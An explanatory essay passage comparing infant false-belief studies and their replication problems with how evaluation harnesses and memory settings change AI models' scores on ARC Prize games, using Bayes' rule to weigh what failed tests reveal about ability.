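Infants seem to pass false-belief tests based on looking time years before children can say where Maxi will look. This is the best-known claim about hidden ability in children. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon published the first such experiment in 2005. Their 15-month-olds watched a person reach for an object. The infants looked longer when she reached somewhere other than where she believed the object was, whether her belief was true or false, as if the reach had surprised them.

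If infants understand false beliefs, children improve at around age 4 partly because they can cope with more kinds of test. Their earlier failures would resemble GPT-5.6 Sol's low score with the Standard harness.

But researchers have had trouble reproducing the infant results. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2018) tested 18-month-olds, whose looking times suggested no clear expectation about what a person with a false belief would do. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds several tests that don't require talking. The original findings did not replicate for *anticipatory looking* (where a child looks before somebody acts) or for a task based on interaction with an adult. One of the groups behind the original findings has also failed to reproduce its own results. The question-and-answer tasks that older children pass, by contrast, replicate very well.

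Infants may have a simpler skill. Powell and colleagues suggest that 18-month-olds keep track of who knows something and who doesn't, without representing what the ignorant person believes. An infant who merely expects ignorant people to search in the wrong place would also look longer when such a person goes straight to the right one.

ManyBabies 2, a collaboration of many laboratories, planned a much larger test of anticipatory looking, with 520 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 408 adults. The test compares people who know where something is with people who don't. It can therefore show whether toddlers track knowledge and ignorance, but showing that they understand false beliefs would take a further experiment.

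Hidden ability is much easier to establish in a model than in an infant. Evaluators can run identical weights in two harnesses, in either order, and repeat both runs as often as their budget allows, whereas an infant gets bored and may remember the first test. But in both cases, a more generous test can measure something other than the intended ability. Infants might pass by expecting ignorant people to make mistakes, and a model might pass because its harness contains the strategy.

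### Writing, notation and calculators

Astra's jump has a human parallel, because people can also suddenly get better at a task without learning anything. Few adults can multiply 4,738 by 6,925 in their heads, since the usual method produces 16 single-digit products that they have to keep track of and add up correctly. With pencil and paper, many adults who can't do this in their heads can do it in a few minutes, without learning any more arithmetic. The paper holds the intermediate results, much as the Provider Adapter preserves what Astra has worked out so far.

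A pencil doesn't help a 4-year-old with this problem. It helps adults because they spent years learning to write numbers and carry digits. A calculator requires less training, but its user still has to know which operation to use. Similarly, OpenAI's models had already learned to use their past reasoning when OpenAI turned on the setting that retains it. So people and models can both improve suddenly when the test set-up changes, without new learning, if they already know how to use the support.

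But people keep learning while they use a tool, whereas a model's weights don't change through use. Someone who does written arithmetic every day, for example, may get better or worse at mental arithmetic.

Astra can also make its own tools. In its notes on one game, it developed a shorthand for the positions of objects and the order of planned moves. When ARC Prize let it run code in a different harness, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. People mostly inherit notation that took others centuries to develop. Astra developed its shorthand within one game, but it can use it in the next only if a person or some software saves it.

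ARC Prize cautions that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so scores achieved with those tools reflect the model and tools together. But the testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, which the Standard harness prevents a model from doing. The Provider Adapter is closer to the human testers' conditions in this respect. Astra's best-known result against people, fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, also comes from the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness may therefore be better for comparing models with one another, and the Provider Adapter for comparing them with people.

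### What a failed test shows

A failure is informative if a learner with the ability would probably have passed. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{able}\mid\text{fail})}{P(\text{unable}\mid\text{fail})}=\frac{P(\text{able})}{P(\text{unable})}\times\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{able})}{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{unable})}$$

In Lencevicius' experiment, a model that could not use the fact would guess among ten options and fail 90% of the time. The OpenAI model could use the fact, but it failed 92.5% of the time when the harness had dropped the fact from the history. The last fraction is then about 1.03, so a failure is almost no evidence either way. With the full history, the model never failed in 200 trials, so its true failure rate is probably below 1.5%. A failure in that set-up would cut the odds that a model has the ability by a factor of about 60.

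If a child can't build the pyramid alone, this shows only that they need help, and a tutor can find out how much by offering some. It is more informative when 3-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the green cupboard. Wellman and colleagues found that children this age give the wrong answer too consistently to be guessing, and that easier versions of the task don't remove the improvement with age. These failures are good evidence that 3-year-olds don't yet use other people's false beliefs to answer such questions, but they can't settle what infants understand. An infant whose looking shows no pattern may have lost interest, so a single null result is weak evidence. Repeated failures in several laboratories are better evidence that the original effect is fragile or absent.

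A model's failure with the Standard harness shows that it can't do the task with that kind of memory, which is useful to know if people will use the model that way. To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, evaluators need it to fail in the strongest set-up they can build, after a serious effort to elicit the ability with prompts, tools and light further training. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the custom harness on both games in the table. It nearly mastered one of them with the harness, so its first score on that game was very weak evidence of inability. It scored 0.0% again on the other, which is stronger evidence, although a third harness could still change the result.
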